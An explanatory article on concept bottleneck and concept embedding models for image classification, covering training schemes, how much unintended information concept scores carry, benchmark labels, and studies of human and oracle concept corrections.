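# Concept bottleneck and concept embedding models, and whether their concepts stay free of unintended content

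## What is a concept bottleneck model?

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an image on a fixed list of properties, called concepts, that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". It then predicts a label from those scores alone, so the scores form a bottleneck between the image and the label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its usual form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

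The design appeals to people who are responsible for a classifier's output, especially doctors, because they can read the scores behind a label and overwrite any that look wrong. Both uses assume that the score for "black wing" carries information only about black wings. Researchers dispute whether this is true, and much of the research on these models since 2020 concerns that question.

An ordinary image classifier has no such list. It is a neural network that turns pixels into layer after layer of learned numbers, called activations, and finally into a label. Training is "end-to-end", meaning that it adjusts all the layers at once with only the correct label as a target. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist using such a network to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. If the network grades a knee as severe, the radiologist may want to know whether it would still do so if it had not detected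 a bone spur. The radiologist cannot test this directly, because no single number inside the network stands for bone spurs.

One thing to try is a probe: a small model, usually linear, that a researcher fits to the activations of a finished network in order to predict a concept from them. A successful probe establishes that the activations contain information about bone spurs. It doesn't establish that the network uses this information when it grades the knee. To find out, one would have to take the bone spur away and leave the rest alone, and as Koh and colleagues point out, a combination of activations that predicts a concept well gives no clear recipe for changing that concept alone. (Probes were also less accurate in their tests, with about 9% of bird attributes wrong against 3% for a bottleneck model.)

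This objection is now weaker. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) fitted a probe using a small set of images with concept labels. They then searched for the nearest set of activations at which the probe gave the desired concept value, and ran the rest of the network from there. These edits improved predictions on synthetic data and on photographs of animals and everyday objects, but they improved predictions on chest x-rays only after the network was fine-tuned to respond to them. Chest x-rays are the closest of these cases to the radiologist's knee example, so the 2020 objection is still reasonable for a medical network without this fine-tuning.

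Computer vision systems were already using named properties as an intermediate step before deep learning dominated the field. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) trained 65 separate classifiers for traits such as "smiling", "wearing hat" and "gray hair". A final classifier then compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used a layer of attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training images, relying instead on a description of each animal's attributes. The dataset, which the Austrian research institute ISTA hosts as *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), contains 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each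 kind.

End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than these systems, and the approach remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce. Koh and colleagues added a method for converting almost any modern network into a concept bottleneck model. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a training penalty that ties each unit to its concept.

### Notation

Write x for the image, y for its true label and c = (c₁, …, cₖ) for the true values of its k concepts. In the simplest case each cⱼ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The model has two parts. The concept encoder g maps the image to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps those to a predicted label:

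ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

The encoder g is usually a large network pretrained on a general collection of photographs, and f is small. For knees, Koh and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, as the basis of g and a three-layer network as f. For birds, they used Inception-v3, another standard network, and a single linear layer. Researchers evaluate such a model by its concept accuracy (how well ĉ matches c) and its task accuracy (how well ŷ matches y).

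Because the label is computed as f(g(x)), a person can intervene by replacing a predicted concept with their own value and recomputing the label. A multi-task network looks similar but doesn't allow this. It predicts the concepts and the label separately from shared features, so overwriting a concept doesn't change the label. Another similar design adds a side channel, which gives f other information from the image along with the concepts. Overwriting a concept then changes the label, but the side channel may also carry information about that concept, so the person can't tell what the concept alone contributed.

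An intervention changes a number in the model, and the result doesn't show what would happen to the patient if the concept itself changed. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Reducing the swelling would then do nothing for the arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve its prediction of the arthritis grade.

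### Three ways to train it

Training requires images with both concept labels and a final label. L_C measures the error on the concepts, L_Y measures the error on the final label, and i indexes the training images. The three schemes that Koh and colleagues compared differ in what f is trained on and in whether the final label is used to train g.

In independent training the two parts never meet until the model is in use:

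g minimises Σᵢ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is trained on the true concepts, but in use it receives predicted concepts, which contain errors it was not trained to handle.

Sequential training removes this mismatch. It trains g in the same way, freezes it, and then trains f on what g actually produces:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), with g fixed

Joint training fits both parts at once:

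f and g together minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) ]

The concept weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors relative to label errors. As λ goes to 0, the concept term disappears, leaving an ordinary end-to-end network with one narrow layer whose units are named after concepts but not trained to match them. As λ grows without limit, the concept labels alone determine g, and f is trained on g's outputs, which is sequential training. At values in between, label errors can also change the concept scores. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best task accuracy among models that kept their concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task.

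Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, summarize the usual view of the trade-off between label accuracy and keeping concepts true to their intended meanings. Joint training often gives the most accurate labels, but its concepts can drift from those meanings. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to them but tends to give less accurate labels. They place sequential training between the two and use it themselves.

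### Logit, soft and hard concepts

The encoder can pass on a concept in different forms. Its raw output is a logit, which can be any number and is positive if the concept is probably present and negative if it is probably absent. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts a logit ℓ into a probability between 0 and 1. A model that passes on these probabilities has soft concepts. A model with hard concepts passes on a 0 or 1 instead. For example, *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding groups of images on which a classifier fails, gets these values by thresholding the probability at 0.5.

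Logits are convenient for training, and Koh and colleagues used them for the sequential and joint bird models. But they make intervening harder, because no particular logit corresponds to "certainly present" and someone has to choose a value to represent it.

Hard concepts bring a difficulty of their own. Training works by small adjustments, and a cut at 0.5 doesn't respond to small adjustments. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, gets round this by treating ĉ as a set of coin flips and averaging the predicted label over the possible outcomes:

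p(y | x) = Σ over c′ of p(y | c′) p(c′ | x)

Here c′ runs over all 2ᵏ combinations of present and absent concepts. With 112 concepts, the sum has too many terms to compute one by one, so Park's model estimates the average from random samples.

Papers use "hard" and "soft" in different ways. Park calls a model hard if its label predictor receives zeros and ones. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) call a model hard only if it was also trained independently, and all their "soft" and "logit" models were trained jointly. Their comparisons of hard and soft models therefore change both the label predictor's input and the training method.

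### A small example

Suppose a model uses three soft concepts to grade a knee as severe or not severe. The numbers in this example are invented, and the real task has more concepts and grades.

| Concept | Logit | Soft score | Hard value | Weight in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Hardened bone | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.0 |

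The label predictor f is linear. It multiplies each soft score by its weight, adds up the results and subtracts 2.0. A total above zero means "severe".

2.0 × 0.90 + 1.5 × 0.70 + 1.0 × 0.20 − 2.0 = 1.05

The knee is severe, with a probability of σ(1.05), or about 0.74. Now the radiologist decides that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0:

2.0 × 0 + 1.5 × 0.70 + 1.0 × 0.20 − 2.0 = −0.75

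The probability falls to about 0.32 and the label changes to "not severe", so this model would not have called the knee severe without the spur. Setting "hardened bone" to 0 instead would have given a total of 0.85 and left the label unchanged.

Removing the bone spur did not change the other two scores because the standard model treats concepts as independent of each other given the image. As Park notes, correcting one concept therefore does not update the others, even when the concepts nearly always occur together.

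With hard values, the totals would have been 1.5 before the correction and −0.5 after it, and the labels would have been the same. A second knee that differs only in its bone spur score, 0.97 instead of 0.90, would get the same total as the first from a hard model, but a total 0.14 higher from a soft one. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the extra 0.07 in the score reflects anything about bone spurs.

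### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested their models on two datasets whose concept labels were produced in different ways, and this difference affects nearly every later result.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which collected images and clinical data from people with osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. Each of the 36,369 data points, from 4,172 patients, is one knee at one of five visits. The label is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity. Koh and colleagues started with 18 clinical concepts and dropped eight that were absent in at least 95% of the training images. The remaining ten are bone spurs and hardened bone, each at four places in the joint, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. All ten are ordinal, with ordered degrees, and each image has its own values.

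These labels are incomplete for participants neither of whose knees ever reached grade 2. For them, the radiologists recorded only the joint space, and Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, set the other concepts to zero. Some zeros therefore reflect a low grade rather than a radiologist's assessment of the bone. Filling in zeros also made most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees by their concepts, so the researchers merged the two grades, reducing the five-level scale to four levels, 0 to 3.

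The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has labels for 312 yes-or-no attributes, which cover features such as wing colour and beak shape. One crowdworker, not a bird expert, labelled each photograph, and workers disagreed about, for instance, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph was labelled as having black wings. They then kept the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 binary concepts.

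The vote makes the labels cleaner, but they then describe the species rather than the bird in the image. A crow photographed from the front, with its wings out of sight, is still labelled as having black wings, and a female is labelled with the majority's plumage. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-level labels with the original annotations and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to annotations that the workers had marked as definite raised this to just 84%, so careless labelling can't fully explain the disagreement. They also point out that a model that recognises the species can look up all 112 concepts in a table and score 100% on concept accuracy without detecting any of them in the image. CUB is nonetheless the standard visual benchmark for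 these models.

### Measuring what a score contains

**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes how well a score separates images with a concept from images without it. Take one image of each kind at random. The AUC is the probability that the image with the concept gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. AUC is useful on CUB because the average concept is absent about nine times out of ten, so a model that always answered "absent" would reach roughly 90% concept accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

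**Entropy** measures how uncertain one is about a quantity before seeing it. For a quantity Z that takes the value z with probability p(z),

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A concept that is present in one image out of ten has about 0.47 bits, since "absent" is a safe bet. The species of a bird, if all 200 are equally common, has log₂ 200, or about 7.64 bits.

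**Mutual information** is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(Z; W) = H(Z) − H(Z | W)

where H(Z | W) is the average entropy that Z has left once W is known. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and it equals H(Z) if W settles Z completely. The species-level labels of CUB make for an easy calculation. The species there fixes the concept, so the mutual information between them is simply the entropy of the concept, 0.47 bits for one that is present a tenth of the time. That is about 6% of the 7.64 bits needed to name the species. Parisini and colleagues express the information that a concept holds about the label as a share of H(y) in just this way. For predicted scores, which vary continuously, there is no exact calculation of this kind, and they estimate the quantity from how closely the data points cluster. A true binary concept can never hold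 more than 1 bit. A logit has no such ceiling, and in principle one number could identify all 200 species.

The same notation gives a definition of a **complete concept set**, one whose true values are enough to predict the label. Once c is known, the image should have nothing to add about y:

I(y; x | c) = 0

Concept bottleneck models assume that their set of concepts is complete, as Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) point out in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for such models. The set is incomplete if the input contains any information about the label that the concepts leave out. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) illustrates this with the concepts "red" and "edible", which can stay the same while the object in the picture changes from an apple to something else.

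Whether CUB is complete depends on which labels are used. The species-level labels are complete, but they identify the species only because a vote gave every image of a species the same labels. For the per-image labels, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' annotations without the photographs, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy on species. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the concepts carry a lot of information, but reported accuracies for widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, and Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a rough reference point rather than a ceiling. Still, the gap is hard to attribute to noise alone, so it is reasonable to regard CUB's per-image labels as incomplete.

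**Disentanglement** means that each part of a representation encodes one underlying factor and no other. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats an image as generated by its concepts c₁, …, cₘ and by nuisances, which are everything else that affects the image, such as lighting or background. The encoder turns the image into representations z₁, …, zₘ, one per concept. They are disentangled if each zⱼ changes when cⱼ changes and stays the same when only the other concepts or the nuisances change. None of the three training schemes requires this. The concept loss is low whenever zⱼ can be used to predict cⱼ, regardless of what else zⱼ contains.

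Disentangled concept scores can still be statistically dependent. Park observes that a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat as well, so the true labels of the two concepts are correlated. If their scores are also correlated across a set of test photographs, the encoder may have mixed up the two concepts, or it may have identified both correctly.

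## How accurate are these models, and what happens when a person corrects a concept?

Koh and colleagues found that giving the label predictor only concept scores, instead of the whole image, reduced accuracy modestly on birds and not at all on knees. They measured the knee models by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted and true grade on a scale from 0 to 3. For birds, they measured the share of photographs that a model assigned to the wrong species, so lower is better in both columns.

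| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Multi-task network | 0.425 | 0.162 |

The multi-task network has no bottleneck but, unlike the standard network, it also learns from the concept labels. It came close to the best bottleneck models on the knee task and beat every other model on the bird task. The bottleneck models' small lead over the standard network on the knee task may therefore come partly from the concept labels.

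Joint training was about four percentage points more accurate than sequential training at identifying bird species. The main difference is that joint training uses species prediction errors to adjust the encoder, so the extra accuracy most likely comes from changes that the species labels made to the concept scores. Concept error was similar for the two models, at 3.1% for joint and 3.4% for sequential, so it doesn't reveal these changes.

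The probes' error of about 9% on bird concepts is worse than it sounds, because always answering "absent" would do almost as well. A more informative measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of "present" predictions that are right with the share of present concepts that the model finds. The F1 score was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes.

On the knee data, concept labels also reduced the number of images needed. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the images did as well as the standard network trained on all of them. Concept labels did not reduce the number of images needed on the bird data.

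### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck protects a model from misleading backgrounds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In the training images, they paired each species with a randomly chosen kind of place, so a network could learn to recognise the species from the background. They shuffled these pairings in the test images, so black-billed cuckoos, which had always appeared on forest paths in training, might now appear in coffee shops.

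The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to many species sharing each concept. During training, birds with black wings appear against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor guide to black wings even though it predicts the species perfectly.

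The protection was only partial, as the bottleneck models still misclassified nearly half the birds. Their concept error was about 7%, twice that on the ordinary photographs, which suggests that the new backgrounds disturbed the concept scores too. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn against generalising from it. Whether a bottleneck helps depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use, and they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. For example, a concept found in only one species would have been tied to one background as tightly as the species itself.

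### How a correction works

In the invented knee example, a radiologist overwrote one concept score and the label predictor ran again on the edited scores. In their 2020 experiments, Koh and colleagues used an oracle instead of a person. The oracle is a program that looks up the correct value in the dataset's own labels.

For knees, Koh and colleagues could enter the oracle's value directly into the list of scores. For birds, the sequential and joint label predictors take logits as input, so the researchers needed logits to stand for "present" and "absent". They took these from the logits the model had produced for that concept across the training images, using the 95th percentile (the value that only 5% of those logits exceed) if the concept was present and the 5th percentile if it was absent.

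This workaround is rough. Each of the rarest concepts in the bird dataset applies to ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. For such a concept, the 95th percentile is near the lowest logit among the birds that have it, so a correction to "present" may enter a value that only weakly indicates the concept.

For the knee task, Koh and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one helped on a separate set of images, then corrected them in that order for every patient. Correcting the first two concepts reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the concept labels came from a single radiologist, whereas two readers assessed the grade and a third settled certain disagreements. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that showing it would require studies with people.

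How much a correction helped depended on the training scheme. The independent knee model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but the best of the three once the oracle had replaced all ten concepts. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, so each correction brought its input closer to its training data. A sequential or joint label predictor learns from the encoder's outputs, including their consistent errors. Suppose the encoder usually outputs 1.6 for bone spurs whose true value is 2. The label predictor learns to treat 1.6 as a 2, so it may overestimate the severity when a correction raises the value to 2.

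Corrections can also fail to improve predictions. Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, which put nearly all the weight on the grade, and replacing its concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. (They used the same λ for their main bird model, but the two tasks measure errors on different scales, so the values aren't comparable.) The joint bird model, the most accurate bottleneck model before correction, did not improve with corrections. A version that passed on probabilities instead of logits did improve, but its error before correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the logit version.

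For reasons that remained unexplained, corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor in their knee models with a linear one, although the models had been about equally accurate before correction. Accuracy on labels and concepts is therefore not enough to predict how a model will respond to a correction.

Laguna and colleagues later defined a separate measure for this, called intervenability. In the notation used here, with c′ for the concept values after a correction, it is the average over images and corrections of

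L_Y(f(ĉ), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y)

This is the label error before the correction minus the label error after it, so a positive value means corrections help. They found that ordinary chest x-ray networks, fine-tuned to increase this quantity, responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. They tested jointly and sequentially trained bottleneck models but no independently trained one, the kind that responded best in 2020.

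Correcting concepts can raise overall accuracy and still make some predictions wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, on the same bird dataset, edits based on the concept labels raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits fixed 61% of the model's errors but also changed 10% of the predictions that had been right.

### Which concept to correct first

A doctor will not check 112 concepts for every image, so it matters which ones come first. Koh and colleagues used one fixed order for all knees and a random order for birds. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed choosing afresh for each image. Their method, CooP, gives every unchecked concept a score and asks about the highest:

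score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept. Influence is the expected change in the current label's probability if the concept's value became known. Cost is what it takes to get an answer. A small set of validation images is enough to tune the weights on these three quantities.

The invented knee from the previous section illustrates the first two terms. Removing the bone spur would change the label, but the model gives the spur a 90% probability, so a question about it would probably change little. The score for narrowed joint space is 0.70, and setting it to 0 would bring the total to exactly zero, halfway between "severe" and "not severe". Joint space scores higher on both uncertainty and influence, so at equal cost CooP would select that question first.

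CooP outperformed both random choice and the best fixed order on birds, knees and chest x-rays. Chauhan and colleagues report the size of this advantage inconsistently, as a 5–10% gain from five questions in their abstract and 20–25% over fixed orders in their results section. For chest x-rays, they also consulted specialists and scored each finding 1, 3 or 10 by how hard it is to label. CooP was more accurate for the same total score when it took these scores into account.

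Correcting the most uncertain concepts first is a simpler rule that is also effective. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of ordering corrections. On birds, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 with this rule. When one question settled a whole group of concepts, such as every possible wing colour, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the rule. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin images with clinical concepts, the best rule was to correct the concept with the largest expected effect on the label, and its advantage over random order was smaller. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of synthetic tests, also directs a limited number of corrections to the concepts that most affect the label.

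These results share a weakness, because on birds some of the benefit of asking about uncertain concepts probably comes from information that no user would have. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, a photograph shows a bird with closed wings and a shaded tail, and CooP selected the wing shape and the colour under the tail to ask about. Chauhan and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model can't predict either from the image, but a person looking at the same photograph couldn't see them either. The oracle could answer because its labels describe the species.

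Koh and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by withholding the oracle's answer for body parts that were out of sight and, according to their appendix, setting those concepts to 0. Shin and colleagues found that this common practice introduces errors of its own. They tested only bird photographs on which the model had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. Setting the hidden concepts to 0 raised the error to more than seven times its starting level, because a 0 for "black wings" counts as evidence against a black tern even when the bird's wings are just out of view.

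Shin and colleagues also found that correcting every concept brought the bird error down to 0% but left an error of about 29% on SkinCon. The first figure reflects the completeness of the species-level bird labels. (On SkinCon, corrections even increased the error of sequential and joint models, and Shin and colleagues suspect leakage, whose harms a later section takes up.)

### Corrections from people

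An oracle is never unsure or mistaken, but people often are. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) simulated users who enter a probability, such as 0.6, when they can't tell whether a concept is present. Their corrections helped much less than an oracle's, both in standard bottleneck models and in concept embedding models (described in the next section). Training on similarly uncertain concept labels recovered some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

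In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide when to hand a concept or the final label to a person. In the bird task, they simulated fallible people based on the confidence that the original crowdworkers had recorded. Handing concepts to these simulated people brought no advantage.

The species-level labels make honest corrections look even worse. The crowdworkers in Saralajew and colleagues' comparison matched those labels only about 82% of the time, while the bottleneck models of 2020 matched them about 97% of the time. A user who enters what the photograph shows will therefore often move a score away from the value the benchmark counts as true. Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns with white underparts. Most photographs of the species show black underparts, so the label predictor has learned to associate the species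 with black, and an honest correction to white can produce the wrong species.

Few studies have tested corrections by real users. Much recent work, even in medicine, still relies on an oracle that supplies the correct concept values. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), on cancer imaging, reports that replacing the wrong concepts raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. It leaves tests with radiologists to future work.

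In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues report what they describe as the first studies of people working with these models. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model's help. Seven of them changed concept scores, making 93 changes in all, but only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. About half the changes were meant to fix an error, and the rest to explore how the model would respond. The edited concepts generally matched the dataset's labels at least as well as the model's own scores had, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Participants who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model did not weigh the concepts as the doctors did.

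In the same study, 104 people played Blackjack while a model suggested moves. Among players who could change concepts, those who did played better than those who didn't when the model was deliberately weakened (84.3% correct moves against 75.7%) and slightly worse when it was accurate (83.8% against 86.6%). The difference across all players was not statistically significant, but with 13 people in each group, only a large effect would have reached significance.

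Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, and analysed results from 705 online participants. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. Each participant received one of four kinds of support and judged ten items, eight of which the model got right.

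| Support | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

In the sparrow task, participants who saw concepts did significantly better than those without support, but participants who saw only the label did not. In the email task, all three kinds of support helped by similar amounts. But when the model labeled an email incorrectly, 68% of participants who saw fixed concepts still answered correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw only the label.

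The last two rows are the fairest test of corrections, because people were randomly assigned to groups that differed only in whether they could change a concept. Being able to do so added nothing for emails and one percentage point for sparrows. Bogani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the interactive part is especially valuable. Their main evidence comes from leaving out the users who could change concepts but never did, about a third of that group. This raises the sparrow figure to 86%, just significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). However, people who choose to change concepts may be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it is the whole explanation, because leaving out such users made no difference for emails.

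Users were more likely to change a concept when the model had it wrong. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, the figures were 22% and 9%, which is consistent with the email concepts being vaguer, such as "time pressure" or "operational tone". In both tasks, users who changed concepts rated the model lower than label-only users did on one of eight trust questions, the one about whether it could outperform a human novice.

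The conditions favoured corrections. Bogani and colleagues chose sparrow photographs in which all the concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, because species-level labels might have confused the participants. They also limited each task to six concepts and two classes. They expect that with more classes, users would be less sure of their own judgment and so need more help, but would also have more concepts to check.

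## How does a concept embedding model represent a concept with two vectors?

A bottleneck that gives each concept a single score can lose accuracy when its concept set is incomplete. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) builds an extreme case from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. It treats every combination of eight attributes as a separate class, which gives 2⁸ = 256 classes, but provides concept labels for only six of the eight. Four classes remain possible even when all six values are known, so a standard bottleneck model can only guess among them unless its scores carry information beyond the six concepts.

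The loss of accuracy can be large. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) trained models on the bird photographs with only a quarter of the concept groups. The accuracy of a jointly trained model with soft concepts fell from 75.0% to 59.7%.

One remedy is a hybrid model, which widens the bottleneck with units that have no concept labels and are trained only to reduce label errors. On CelebA, these units raised accuracy from 25.1% to 30.2%, but correcting concepts then had little effect on the predicted label. Only six of the bottleneck's 96 units stood for concepts. Correcting all six leaves the other 90 unchanged, and the label predictor can still rely on them.

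A concept embedding model (CEM) can have just as many units, but it divides them among the concepts. Each concept gets a vector instead of a single number, and correcting the concept replaces the whole vector.

### From the image to the label

The first part of the encoder is an ordinary image network, a ResNet-34 in the experiments with photographs. It turns the image into a list of numbers h, called a latent code, which all the concepts share. For each concept, two small layers then turn h into two vectors of length m, one for the concept being present and one for its being absent:

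ĉⱼ⁺ = a(Wⱼ⁺h + bⱼ⁺)

ĉⱼ⁻ = a(Wⱼ⁻h + bⱼ⁻)

Every concept has its own weights W and offsets b for each of the two layers. The function a is a "leaky ReLU", which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero.

Next, a scoring function reads both vectors and estimates the probability that the concept is present:

p̂ⱼ = σ(w · [ĉⱼ⁺, ĉⱼ⁻] + v)

The square brackets mean that the two vectors are placed end to end. All concepts share the same w and v, which saves parameters. With m = 16, the scoring function has 33 parameters, however many concepts there are. Because the function is shared, each concept's two layers must produce vectors from which this one function can predict whether the concept is present.

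The model then blends the two vectors in proportion to the probability:

ĉⱼ = p̂ⱼ ĉⱼ⁺ + (1 − p̂ⱼ) ĉⱼ⁻

This blend, called the concept embedding, is close to ĉⱼ⁺ when the concept is almost certainly present and close to ĉⱼ⁻ when it is almost certainly absent. The model joins all k embeddings into one list of k·m numbers and passes it to the label predictor f, a single linear layer. For birds, with 112 concepts and m = 16, the list has 1,792 numbers, but the user sees only the 112 probabilities.

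Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained all the parts jointly. They used the standard joint training loss, except that the concept term applies to the probabilities p̂, while the label predictor receives the embeddings ĉ. They set λ to 5 for birds and to 1 for the other tasks. As in a standard model, the concept term does not limit what the vectors contain besides their concept.

A standard model with soft concepts is the special case of this design where m is 1 and, for every image, ĉⱼ⁺ is 1 and ĉⱼ⁻ is 0, which makes the blend equal to p̂ⱼ. A CEM therefore differs in that its vectors have more dimensions and change with the image.

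Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that vectors with 8 to 16 numbers per concept were enough on both photographic datasets, and that longer vectors did not make corrections more effective. Each pass through the training images took less than 10% longer than it did with a standard bottleneck model.

### A correction, step by step

Suppose m = 2 and the concept is "white wings". Two photographs each show a bird with white wings, but the model gives the concept a probability of only 0.1 in both. The vectors below are invented. The last two rows assume that the label predictor uses weights of 1.0 and −0.5 for this concept when it computes its total for one species.

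| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "present", ĉ⁺ | (2.0, 0.5) | (1.2, 1.0) |
| Vector for "absent", ĉ⁻ | (−0.1, 1.5) | (0.4, 1.1) |
| Embedding at p̂ = 0.1 | (0.11, 1.40) | (0.48, 1.09) |
| Embedding after correction to p̂ = 1 | (2.0, 0.5) | (1.2, 1.0) |
| Contribution to the species before correction | −0.59 | −0.065 |
| Contribution to the species after correction | 1.75 | 0.70 |

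For the first photograph, the embedding before the correction is 0.1 × (2.0, 0.5) + 0.9 × (−0.1, 1.5) = (0.11, 1.40). A person who can see the white wings sets p̂ to 1, which removes the second term and makes the embedding ĉ⁺. If the concept were absent, the person would set p̂ to 0 and the embedding would become ĉ⁻. The model has already computed both vectors, so nobody has to choose a replacement value, whereas Koh and colleagues used percentiles to choose one when correcting logits.

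The two photographs have the same p̂ but different embeddings, because the network computes both vectors from the image. The scoring function reduces four numbers to one, so many different pairs of vectors give the same probability. A user comparing only their concept scores would see no difference between the two photographs, although the label predictor receives different inputs.

The difference remains after a person corrects the concept. In a standard soft model, correcting a concept to "present" sets its value to 1 for every image. In a concept embedding model, the same correction adds 2.34 to the species total for the first photograph and 0.765 for the second. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the main weakness of the design, because a person can choose which of the two vectors to use but can't change the information from the image that it contains.

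### Practising corrections during training

A correction brings in a vector that the label predictor may have had little practice with. Suppose again that a concept is present but p̂ is 0.1. The embedding then consists mostly of ĉ⁻, so the label error mostly adjusts ĉ⁻. If δ is the gradient of the label error with respect to the embedding, the share that passes directly to each vector is

p̂ δ for ĉ⁺, and (1 − p̂) δ for ĉ⁻

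Only a tenth of the direct signal goes to ĉ⁺, although ĉ⁺ is the vector a correction would put in place. Both vectors also receive a signal through p̂.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues address this with RandInt, short for random interventions. At each training step, they replace each concept's p̂ with its true value c with a probability of 0.25, independently of the other concepts. For a replaced concept, the shares become

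c δ for ĉ⁺, and (1 − c) δ for ĉ⁻

The label loss now adjusts only ĉ⁺ when the concept is present and only ĉ⁻ when it is absent. The concept loss still adjusts both vectors, because the scoring function takes both as input. After training, the model always starts from its own probabilities.

On the bird dataset, a higher replacement probability slightly reduced accuracy before corrections but made corrections more effective. Raising it beyond about 0.25 brought little further benefit. Corrections were clearly less effective for CEMs trained without RandInt.

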